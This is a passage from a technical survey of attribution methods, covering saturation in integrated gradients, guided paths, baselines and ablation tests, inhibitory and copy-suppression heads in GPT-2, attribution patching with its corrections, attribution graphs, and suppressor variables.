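In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the scores comes from stretches of the path where the output is nearly flat, or saturated. For each of 2,500 ImageNet images, they explained the logit of the labelled class and split the path where the output had first moved 90% of the way from its baseline value to its final value. They computed scores for the two parts separately. The similarity columns in the table give cosine similarity.

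| Model | Length of the early part | Gross of late part ÷ gross of early part | Similarity of early part to full scores | Similarity of late part to full scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.54 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

By completeness, the late part supplies only 10% of the net. On Inception-v3, its gross was still two and a half times that of the early part, or roughly 23 times as much gross per unit of net. The gradients were smaller on the flat late part than on the steep early part, but they stayed well above zero, and the late part was long.

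Miglani and colleagues proposed Split IG, which keeps only the early part. They measured the gap between the effect of deleting the highest-scoring pixels first and that of deleting the lowest-scoring pixels first, where a larger gap is better. On Inception-v3, the gap was 0.284 for the early part, 0.249 for the full scores and 0.157 for the late part.

However, Split IG can discard real opposition. Suppose the output climbs from 0 to 9 along the path and a veto then brings it down to 2. The split comes at 1.8, on the way up, so Split IG leaves out the veto. Plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path would reveal the drop, as Miglani and colleagues recommend doing.

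*EAP-GP* (2025) reports that saturation also affects integrated gradients when the straight line runs between two sets of activations inside a network.

### Guided Integrated Gradients

In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) found that the noise from different points on the path often doesn't cancel, although in principle it could. They attribute this to correlation between the gradients at those points, which makes irrelevant pixels keep collecting scores of the same sign.

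Their method changes the path. At each step, it considers only the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, and moves the 10% of them with the smallest absolute gradients towards the input. It moves pixels with large gradients later, when their gradients may have fallen. The scores are still complete.

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested guided integrated gradients on closed paths, which started at an image, passed through random points and returned to it. They argued that every pixel should score zero, because each closed path has a reverse that gives the opposite scores. Over 10,000 paths, the mean squared error of ordinary integrated gradients was 3.6 to 5.2 times that of the guided version, depending on the network. But the opposite scores of reversed paths only imply that each pixel's average over all closed paths is zero. A single closed path can correctly give non-zero scores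 to features that interact.

In a second test, they measured how often the scores ranked a pixel inside the human-annotated area above one outside it. On ImageNet with an Inception network, this rate rose from 0.655 to 0.712. On retina scans, it fell from 0.833 to 0.619, but rose to 0.863 when they forced the path back to the straight line at 20 points.

A smaller gross from this method is weak evidence against a veto, because the method approximates the path that minimises the gross (the sum of absolute contributions). For the clipped spam filter, that path adds the known sender first, while the output is still clipped at zero, and then the links. The links score +2 and the sender scores 0, so the sender's veto does not appear in the scores.

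### Shattered gradients and sharp models

Noise can also come from the gradient at a single point. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues computed the gradients of untrained ReLU networks at 256 evenly spaced inputs. The gradients of a 24-layer network looked like white noise. In theory, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ for a neuron L layers below the output, or about 0.001 for ten layers. The correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L, in networks with batch normalisation and skip connections, which let signals bypass layers.

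*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that the gradient can change much faster than the prediction, which makes explanations based on it noisy. A pixel's gradient × input score can therefore change sign between two almost identical images.

Balduzzi and colleagues' theory describes networks before training, and they expect shattering to decrease during training. This is consistent with the correlated gradients that Kapishnikov and colleagues found in trained networks. Whether noise is correlated matters because averaging over many points reduces only independent noise.

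Some apparent noise may accurately describe the model. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in how smooth their version of ReLU was. Networks with sharper functions had grainier gradients. They conclude that grainy gradients reflect the network's reliance on fine detail, and that a smoothed map describes a smoother substitute for the network. But a network can be sensitive to a pixel that didn't contribute to the change in output between baseline and input, so a grainy map still needs the four-run test.

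*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) proves that the sign can also depend on how much of the path the method uses. For example, if the output rises by 3 over the first half of the path and falls by 2 over the second, the average gradient is positive over the whole path but negative over the half nearest the input. The paper recommends squaring the gradients, which prevents positive and negative values from cancelling but also removes the sign.

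### Better paths or more baselines

Recent methods use generative models to find curved paths whose intermediate images look more realistic. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, show that these methods usually change the baseline as well as the path, so it is unclear which change helped. With the endpoints fixed, a new path can only move credit between features that interact.

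They tested the two changes separately on three image data sets and two classifiers. For one generator, straightening the path improved the result in 33 of 48 comparisons and worsened it in 3. For the other, it improved the result in 10, worsened it in 13, and made no detectable difference in 25. Swapping the generated baselines between images improved the result more often than it worsened it, so matching each baseline to its image had no consistent benefit.

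The table shows three of their measures. Deletion is the average probability of the class as the test removes the highest-scoring pixels, and insertion is the average as it adds them. The last column is the correlation between the summed scores of random pixel groups and the fall in output when the test removes each group.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation with effects (higher is better) |
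|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.062 |
| Curved path from the PixelDiT generator | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 |
| Straight line, one random-noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 |
| Straight lines, 16 random-noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 |

Averaging over 16 baselines did best on all three measures. It also beat averaging over 16 different paths from one baseline in 40 of 48 comparisons. Part of the advantage over a black baseline may come from the tests, which replace removed pixels with the data set's average colour, and this is closer to the average of the random baselines than to black. That would not explain why 16 random baselines did better than one.

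The best correlation was only 0.207, so the summed scores for a group of pixels poorly predicted the effect of removing that group. This is a reason to run the model without the group instead of relying on the scores. Kavak and Wachinger did not test methods that find curved paths in an autoencoder's compressed representation.

### Cheaper checks

Some checks use only the scores, so they don't require the user to choose features to remove.

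**Completeness error**, the gap between the sum of the scores and f(x) − f(x′), can be small even when the individual scores are inaccurate, because their errors can cancel. In the example f = 21 · A · B · (A − B), evaluating the gradient only at the midpoint gives scores of +5.25 and −5.25. These add up to zero, as they should, but the exact scores are +7 and −7.

**Doubling the number of integration steps** reveals this kind of error. If the scores change noticeably, the original number was too small. Stable scores can still be misleading, as in the example, where they settle at +7 and −7 although removing either feature has no effect.

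**Several baselines** show whether the opposition depends on one particular reference. The baselines should lie on different lines to the input, because points on the same line add little. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that averaging over baselines along the original line is equivalent to a single integral that gives more weight to gradients near the input. In the networks that Miglani and colleagues studied, that weighting would favour the saturated part of the path. Agreement between baselines doesn't distinguish separate effects from a veto, since the opposition can persist with every baseline in both cases.

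**Grouping features** means adding up the scores of neighbouring pixels or related columns. If the opposition disappears, it was between features in the same group. It could be noise or a real contrast, as when an edge detector adds the brightness on one side of a line and subtracts it on the other. The only way to tell is to remove each side separately.

### The objection that ablated inputs are unrealistic

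A photograph with a grey rectangle is unlike anything in most training sets, so the output may fall because the image looks strange rather than because the hidden area mattered. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls this distortion missingness bias. Researchers typically measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on the original data and on ablated data. If ablation shifts the predictions towards certain classes, it is doing more than removing information.

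*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) rejects ablation tests for its medical images, where the absence of something can be a diagnostic sign. The paper argues that a good test should favour a map with no scores outside the clinically relevant area. But this assumes that the model uses only that area. If the model relies on a scanner label, its map should fail the test.

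One reply is that the attribution methods use unrealistic inputs too. Integrated gradients runs the network on blends of the input and the baseline, and the Shapley values of A and B are computed from the same four outputs as the test. Someone who rejects the ablated runs as unrealistic would also have to reject those Shapley values.

The ablated outputs are also real outputs of the function the model computes. If the model gives 9 for A alone, then B does suppress A in the model. The objection matters when someone uses this result to predict behaviour on ordinary data, where A may never occur without B.

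Several precautions make the test more informative:

- Remove random groups of features of the same size. If the output falls just as much, the replacement values may be the cause.
- Use more than one replacement, such as a blurred patch and a patch from another image.
- Draw replacement values from real data. Sarpong and Commey distinguish drawing them independently of the features that remain from drawing them to fit those features. The second gives more realistic inputs, but the two agree in general only when the features are independent. If A and B are correlated, a replacement that fits A can restore much of the information in B.
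- If the process that generated the data is known, generate the input again without the feature. Hesse and colleagues compared their pasted patches with such controlled changes.

### What complete, linear methods cannot establish

The four-run test shows what happens when features are removed, but users often have other questions, such as whether a slightly higher income would improve an applicant's credit score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

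The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

With one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). A function that rises steadily from 0 to 9 gets a score of +9. So does one that rises from 0 to 10 at x = 0.9 and then falls to 9 at x = 1, even though a slight increase in x from 0.9 onward would lower its output. The score measures the whole change from the baseline, so its sign need not match the effect of a small increase near the input.

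Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. A user who tries to tell two kinds of behaviour apart from the score therefore faces the limit

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of correctly ruling it out. Guessing at random achieves equality. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the area of interest, and that the model could be any of a rich set of functions, which neural networks satisfy. It does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear.

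The problem also occurs on average across a set of very simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues considered f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the score and the slope had opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases.

The theorem alone does not show that trained networks behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. They tested how well the scores predicted whether a feature mattered and the direction of its effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image tests used individual pixels, so they are weaker evidence about whole regions.

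Their remedy is to run the model on the changes the user cares about. For example, suppose the output can change by at most 1 for each unit of change in the input, and the question is whether a 5% change in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs at random points give a 90% chance of detecting this effect, with no false alarms. The same formula gives only five runs for a single pixel. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this is practical only for specific questions about a few features or groups.

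## Opposing and suppressed components inside language models

Most current language models are transformers, and researchers can score and remove their internal components one at a time. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. In every layer, two kinds of component read from this vector and add to it. An attention head brings in information from earlier tokens and "attends to" the ones it draws on most. A feed-forward layer, or MLP, uses thousands of neurons to process each token's vector separately.

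A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as learned features. Only a few of these features are active on any one input, and many match a recognisable concept.

### Direct contributions to a logit

The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position. Every token t in the vocabulary has an output vector u_t, and its logit is the dot product of u_t with the final, normalised stream. The stream is a sum of everything the components have added, so the logit splits into one term per component:

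direct contribution of component k to token t = c_k · u_t / s

Here c_k is the vector that component k added, and s is the number by which the last normalisation step divides the stream. If s stays fixed, the contributions add up to the logit, apart from a constant. The baseline is a component that adds nothing. The formula covers only the component's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later components.

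The formula also works for a single neuron or learned feature, where c_k is its activation times the vector it writes. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) subtract the average output vector over the whole vocabulary from u_t, which is equivalent to subtracting the mean over classes.

With a logit difference, an inhibitor can have a positive score. Suppose the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John".

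| What the head does | Mary's logit | John's logit | Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies Mary | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Suppresses Mary | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Suppresses John | 0 | −2 | +2 |

### Heads that lower the right answer

Some of the clearest inhibitors are in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gave the correct name (here, Mary) a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

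"Interpretability in the Wild" used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the logit difference between the correct name and the other name. It replaced the head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct path to the logits, so the change could not affect other heads. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer) sharply reduced the logit difference. These "name mover heads" attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 increased the difference, so both had been lowering it.

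Wang and colleagues called these two the negative name mover heads. These heads attend to names as the name movers do, but write in the opposite direction. In a test on the heads' weights alone, reversing the sign of their output put the attended name in the top five predictions 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

The net output is a poor guide to whether an explanation includes negative heads. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads that accounted for 87% of the full model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. A simpler circuit, which left out the negative heads and some backup heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. Its omissions showed up only when they removed more heads from both the circuit and the model and compared the results.

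Automated searches can also miss the negative heads. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports finding both heads and presents this as an advantage over ACDC, an earlier search method.

### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads hedge the model's bets, since a confident mistake is costly in training. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a more specific explanation for head 10.7, which works in three steps:

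1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love" again.
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights fit this account. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes its own logit one of the ten that the head lowers most. In a simplified test of where the head attends, it attended most to the earlier occurrence of the predicted token in 95.7% of cases.

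McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the logit of the attended token, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens the model was predicting most strongly. On ordinary web text, this preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, it preserved 88.1%. The copy suppression account doesn't predict exactly when the head will suppress a token or how strongly.

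The head has a negative score for the correct name's logit in the Mary and John sentences, but it lowers the model's average error on ordinary text. It also makes the model less confident. Without the head's direct effect, GPT-2 small goes from overconfident to underconfident. Whether the head helps or harms depends on the text and on which output is being explained.

Larger models have similar heads. In GPT-2 medium, the test of what a head looks for picked out two of the three most negative heads on the same naming task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes another head in that model, 19.1, that may lower the wrong name's logit directly, without interfering with the heads that copy the right name. This would give the head a positive score on the logit difference, like the head that suppresses John in the table above.

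### Compensation after ablation

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Eight "backup" heads, most of which normally contribute little, copied names to the output. The negative heads also subtracted less, and the direct effect of head 10.7 became positive.

A simplified example shows how this distorts the measurement.

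| Component | Normal run | Name mover ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | +5 | 0 |
| Negative head | −2 | 0 |
| Backup head | 0 | +2 |
| Logit difference | 3 | 2 |

The name mover contributes 5 directly to the output, but ablating it lowers the output by only 1 because two other heads compensate. The negative head was suppressing the name mover's prediction and has nothing to suppress once that prediction is gone. The backup head attends to the name more when no earlier head has copied it.

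McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution changed when they ablated the name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation. Wang and colleagues had suspected that compensation comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in models trained without dropout.

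The negative heads also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 does not suppress a token, the prediction remains strong when it reaches head 11.10, which then suppresses it more. Ablating head 10.7 alone can therefore understate its importance.

The four-run test from the previous section also applies here. With the backup head left out, the output is 3 when the name mover and the negative head are both present, 5 with the name mover alone, and 0 with the negative head alone or with neither. The interaction is 3 − 5 − 0 + 0 = −2, so the negative head acts as a veto that lowers the output only when the name mover is present.

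Two measurements help to separate these effects. Removing the name mover while holding the later components at their original values gives its direct effect, which was 5. This describes what the head wrote in this run. If the later components are allowed to change, the result is the total effect, which was 1 and describes how the model behaves without the head.

Compensation also occurs in much larger models. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) stopped Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating a name from earlier in the text by altering the information that certain heads used. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, altering fewer than half as many heads had the same effect.

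### Telling a model not to use a word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied opposing contributions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with 28 layers. Each of the 2,500 prompts had one natural answer and an added instruction not to use that word. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's probability before the instruction was added was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or above.

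The table compares failures and successes among prompts with a very likely answer. It shows contributions to the forbidden word's logit in the last layer, with the instruction present.

| | Instruction failed | Instruction worked |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward contribution | +12.4 | +9.7 |
| Attention contribution | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Word's probability without the instruction | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Word's probability with the instruction | 0.86 | 0.22 |

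Attention lowered the word's logit whether the instruction worked or failed, but slightly more when it worked. The feed-forward contribution differed more, and was 2.7 logits higher in the failures. A user who looked only for negative contributions would miss most of the difference between the two groups.

When the instruction worked, the last layer's net contribution was still positive (+8.5), even though the forbidden word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell. As in the earlier two-class example, a logit can rise while the probability falls, and Rana's formula doesn't subtract the logits of other words. The logit difference between the forbidden word and the model's substitute answer would be easier to interpret.

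Dividing the prompts by outcome guarantees some difference between the groups, so Rana also intervened on the activations. Replacing those in layers 20–27 with activations from a run without the instruction raised the word's probability by up to 0.38 in the successes. In the failures, the same replacement lowered it by up to 0.15, which suggests that the instruction had sometimes made the word more likely. This is consistent with a direct comparison of probabilities, in which the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

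Attention patterns were less informative, because the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

### Suppression without a negative score

Chen and colleagues score input tokens by passing the predicted token's logit backwards through the model, much as layer-wise relevance propagation does. At each attention head, the method first assigns the credit to the tokens the head attended to, then divides each token's share among the components that produced its attention score and its content.

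Under this rule, a component that suppresses attention can get a score near zero. Suppose a name mover gives Mary and John the same attention score, 2, so each gets half of its attention. If an earlier head lowers John's score to −4, Mary's share rises to 99.8%, which almost doubles what the name mover copies from Mary. The earlier head gets no credit through Mary because it added nothing to Mary's attention score. It gets almost none through John because John now receives so little attention that there is hardly any credit to divide.

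If the earlier head had instead raised Mary's score from 2 to 8, the attention pattern would be identical, but the head would get three quarters of the credit for Mary's score. This is because the method attributes each score separately, even though only the differences between scores matter, as with logits.

The method does detect some suppression of this kind. GPT-2 small has heads that stop the name movers from attending to the repeated name. When Chen and colleagues traced what determines where the name movers attend, these heads appeared in every trace, usually in first place. They support the right name by inhibiting attention to the wrong one, so a negative score for the right answer would misdescribe them.

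A large score can also have little to do with the task. Components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, so Chen and colleagues compared the naming sentences with similar ones that had no single right answer. In layers 2–6, components from the known circuit appeared in the traces 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the comparison sentences. First-layer components appeared almost as often on the comparison sentences as on the naming sentences, which suggests that they act like a constant.

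### Attribution patching

Swapping one internal activation for its value on another input is called activation patching. Its effect on an output L is

effect = L(with the activation swapped) − L(original)

This subtracts in the opposite order from an ablation score, so if L is the right answer's logit, a component that supports the answer gets a negative score. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses the negative log-probability of the right answer as L, so a positive effect again means support.

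Each swap requires another run of the model. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where a is the original activation and a′ is its value on the other input. This is gradient × input with a different baseline and the opposite sign, and it has the same weakness when the output flattens out.

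Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to the connections between components and kept those with the largest absolute scores. Using absolute values keeps strong inhibitors as well as strong supporters. On two of three tasks, the method was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand.

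The individual estimates were less accurate. On one task in a small model, they explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Good circuit recovery is therefore weak evidence that any particular score is right.

Every score will also be zero if the output L measures how far the predictions have moved from the original ones, because that distance is at its minimum in the original run and so its gradient there is zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using outputs such as the logit difference.

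### When direct and indirect effects nearly cancel

An activation can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components that read from the stream. These effects can have opposite signs, as in copy suppression, where a later head partly undoes an earlier head's prediction. If they almost cancel, a small error in estimating either one can reduce the estimated total to zero or reverse its sign.

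| | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | +10 | −9 | +1 |
| Estimate with the indirect effect 10% too large | +10 | −9.9 | +0.1 |
| Estimate with the indirect effect 12% too large | +10 | −10.08 | −0.08 |

Kramár and colleagues proposed a remedy called GradDrop. For each layer, it sets the gradient through that layer to zero and recomputes the estimate. It then sums the absolute values of these estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.

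Suppose the model has 32 layers and the whole indirect effect of −9.9 passes through one of them. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 10, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 30 gives 0.1. The result is (10 + 0 + 30 × 0.1) / 31 = 0.42. This is still less than the true effect of 1, but it is about four times the plain estimate, so the component is more likely to be selected for an exact test.

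GradDrop finds candidates but cannot give their sign because it averages absolute values, so the sign has to come from activation patching. GradDrop also needs up to one extra backward pass per layer.

Kramár and colleagues examined three neurons in Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, using a prompt about the country Barcelona is in. The three were among the neurons that plain attribution patching had most seriously underrated, and GradDrop corrected them. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the size of the total effect, a sign of strong cancellation. The median ratio for neurons with any direct effect was 0.77.

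If the direct and total effects have the same sign, a ratio of 12.2 means that overestimating the size of the indirect effect by only 9% would reduce the score to zero. At a ratio of 5.35, it would take a 23% overestimate. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its error must have another cause, possibly two indirect paths that cancelled.

GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation depends on the prompt. Their combined method, AtP*, also recomputes the attention pattern exactly after a swap, which corrects the errors caused by flat stretches of the softmax function. They patch random groups of components to estimate an upper limit on the largest effect that AtP* still misses.

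### A reliability score from second derivatives

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the error in each score separately. Attribution patching assumes that the output changes in a straight line. If δ = a′ − a is the change in the activation, the largest part of the error for a moderate change is usually the curvature term

½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. One additional backward pass gives this term without computing the whole matrix. The reliability score compares its size with that of the original estimate:

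R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimated effect|

When R is near zero, the correction is small compared with the estimate, and when R is near 1, the two are about the same size. Suppose the estimate is +1. If the curvature term is −1.2, R is 1.2 and the corrected estimate is −0.2, so the sign changes. If the curvature term is +1.2, R is the same, but the corrected estimate is +2.2. When R is high, the sign or size of the estimate may therefore be wrong, and the signed curvature term shows which is more likely.

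Zhang and Wang tested how well R identifies errors of more than 50% in Pythia-410M. A component with such an error had a higher R than one without it 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the large errors, but only 36% of the flagged components had one. By these figures, about 3% of the unflagged components had a large error, so R is more reliable for ruling out large errors than for identifying them. R did much better, above 97%, after they set aside the quarter of components with the smallest effects or the smallest changes in activation.

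Adding the curvature term gives a corrected estimate. Zhang and Wang also split the change into five steps and applied the correction to each. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The "names" task is the one with Mary and John.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
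|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too slow to run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | Too slow to run |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M, where the swap changes the activations so much that the curvature at the starting point poorly predicts the rest of the path. Even five steps barely helped on factual questions. These figures measure the size of the errors, not how often the sign was wrong.

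The score worked as intended for head 4.11 in GPT-2 small. The head had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Its R was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang argue that earlier remedies, including AtP*, fail because they account only for curvature near the patched component, while most of the error arises later in the network. This criticism applies to the part of AtP* that recomputes attention, but another part, GradDrop, acts on later layers. Zhang and Wang left AtP* out of their comparison, so it is unclear which approach handles cancellation better. They also describe a newer method, Guided-AP, which measures a few effects exactly and uses them to correct its estimates of the rest.

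### Attribution graphs

Attribution patching scores each component's effect on the output. Attribution graphs also show how components affect one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward layers using learned features. Each graph covers one prompt and connects the input tokens, the active features and the predicted tokens. It also contains error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

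They hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, which makes the effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is

edge = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The edges into a feature add up to its input, so a form of completeness holds at every feature. Because active features have positive activations, a negative edge from s to t means that s inhibits t.

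A full graph can have millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues replace the edge weights with their absolute values and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. They then sum the strengths of all paths from a node to the output, where a path's strength is the product of its edges. If a feature receives +9 and −7, the two edges get weights of 0.56 and 0.44, so the inhibitor has a good chance of staying in the graph. They also mention setting negative edges to zero, which would give the −7 edge no weight.

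The influence score uses absolute values, so it behaves like gross attribution. Two equally strong paths with opposite effects add up instead of cancelling, so a high score doesn't show whether a feature supports or opposes the output. The signs on the remaining edges show the direction of each step. In a check on pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the earlier feature had on the later one.

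### Suppressed features that never appear

The graph contains only active features, so it omits any feature that others have suppressed completely, along with the edges that suppressed it. This resembles the problem of absent concepts in image classifiers, but here the missing feature is part of the model's computation.

Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the question is about a person familiar from its training data. In a hypothetical case, a "can't answer" feature could receive +4 from the question and −6 from a feature for familiar people.

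| Question about | From the question | From the known-person feature | Total input | "Can't answer" feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | +4 | −6 | −2 | Inactive, not in the graph |
| Michael Batkin (an invented name) | +4 | 0 | +4 | Active |

The −6 determines whether the model answers, but the graph for Michael Jordan shows neither the "can't answer" feature nor the edge that turned it off. A user would see features about Jordan supporting the answer and might conclude that they fully explain it. The omission matters most for hallucinations, where the main question is why the "can't answer" features stayed off.

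Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and looking at features active on at least one prompt in each pair. The user can then add a feature that was active only for the unknown name to the graph for the known name, which makes the inhibitory edges into that feature visible.

*Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models* (Ferrando, 2024) provides causal evidence for a similar mechanism. It used sparse autoencoders to find directions in the model's activations that indicate whether the model recognises a person or a film. Changing the activations along these directions could make the model refuse to answer questions about things it knew.

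Paired prompts work only if the user already suspects what to vary, since a feature that is inactive on both prompts stays hidden. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that would become active after a single ablation. Averaging edges over many prompts doesn't solve the problem, because they count an edge only when both of its features are active, and a reliable inhibitor is never active at the same time as the feature it suppresses.

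Kamath and colleagues later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. They split each attention score into signed terms, one for each pair of features at the two positions. Negative terms can show why a head did not attend to a token, but the user still has to find the important ones by hand. Fully suppressed features remain a problem because the formula for an attention head's contribution to an edge includes the receiving feature's activation. If that activation is zero, the contribution is also zero, however strong the inhibition.

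## Features that are independent of the target but receive large attributions

Suppressor variables carry no information about the target, but they can strongly affect a model's output because they help it remove noise from other features. They are named for suppressing noise, whereas the inhibitory components of language models suppress a prediction or another component.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. Suppose a physiological marker reveals a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. Sex then gets a non-zero score, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

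### A feature that contains only noise

The smallest case has two features,

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

where s is the signal to be predicted and d is noise that is independent of s. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. As Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) point out in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, the weights of 1 and −1 suggest that both features contribute equally, although x₂ contains only noise.

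If s = 1 and d = 5, then x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 5. With a baseline of zero, gradient × input, integrated gradients, the Shapley value and ablation all give x₁ a score of +6 and x₂ a score of −5. The net is 1 and the gross is 11. These effects are real by the four-run test. The output is 1 with both features, 6 with x₁ alone, −5 with x₂ alone and 0 with neither, so the interaction is zero.

| s | d | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Output |
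|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +6 | −5 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | +4 | −5 | −1 |
| 1 | −5 | −4 | +5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

The score of x₂ is always −d. It stays the same when the signal changes sign, and it changes sign with the noise even though the prediction doesn't. The noise also distorts the score of x₁. In the third row, x₁ gets −4 although the signal is positive and x₁ is the only feature that contains it.

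### The same weights on independent features

Now suppose a model predicts the change in a reservoir's water level as inflow minus outflow, and the two vary independently. The weights are again 1 and −1, and an inflow of 6 and an outflow of 5 again get scores of +6 and −5. But this time outflow is related to the target, because a larger outflow goes with a falling water level.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the same weights can cancel noise when features are correlated, or combine separate pieces of evidence when they are independent. A method needs information about the data to tell these cases apart, because the model, the input and the baseline are identical in both. If a method uses only those three and gives zero to the noise feature, it must also give zero to the outflow.

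### Two correlated Gaussian features

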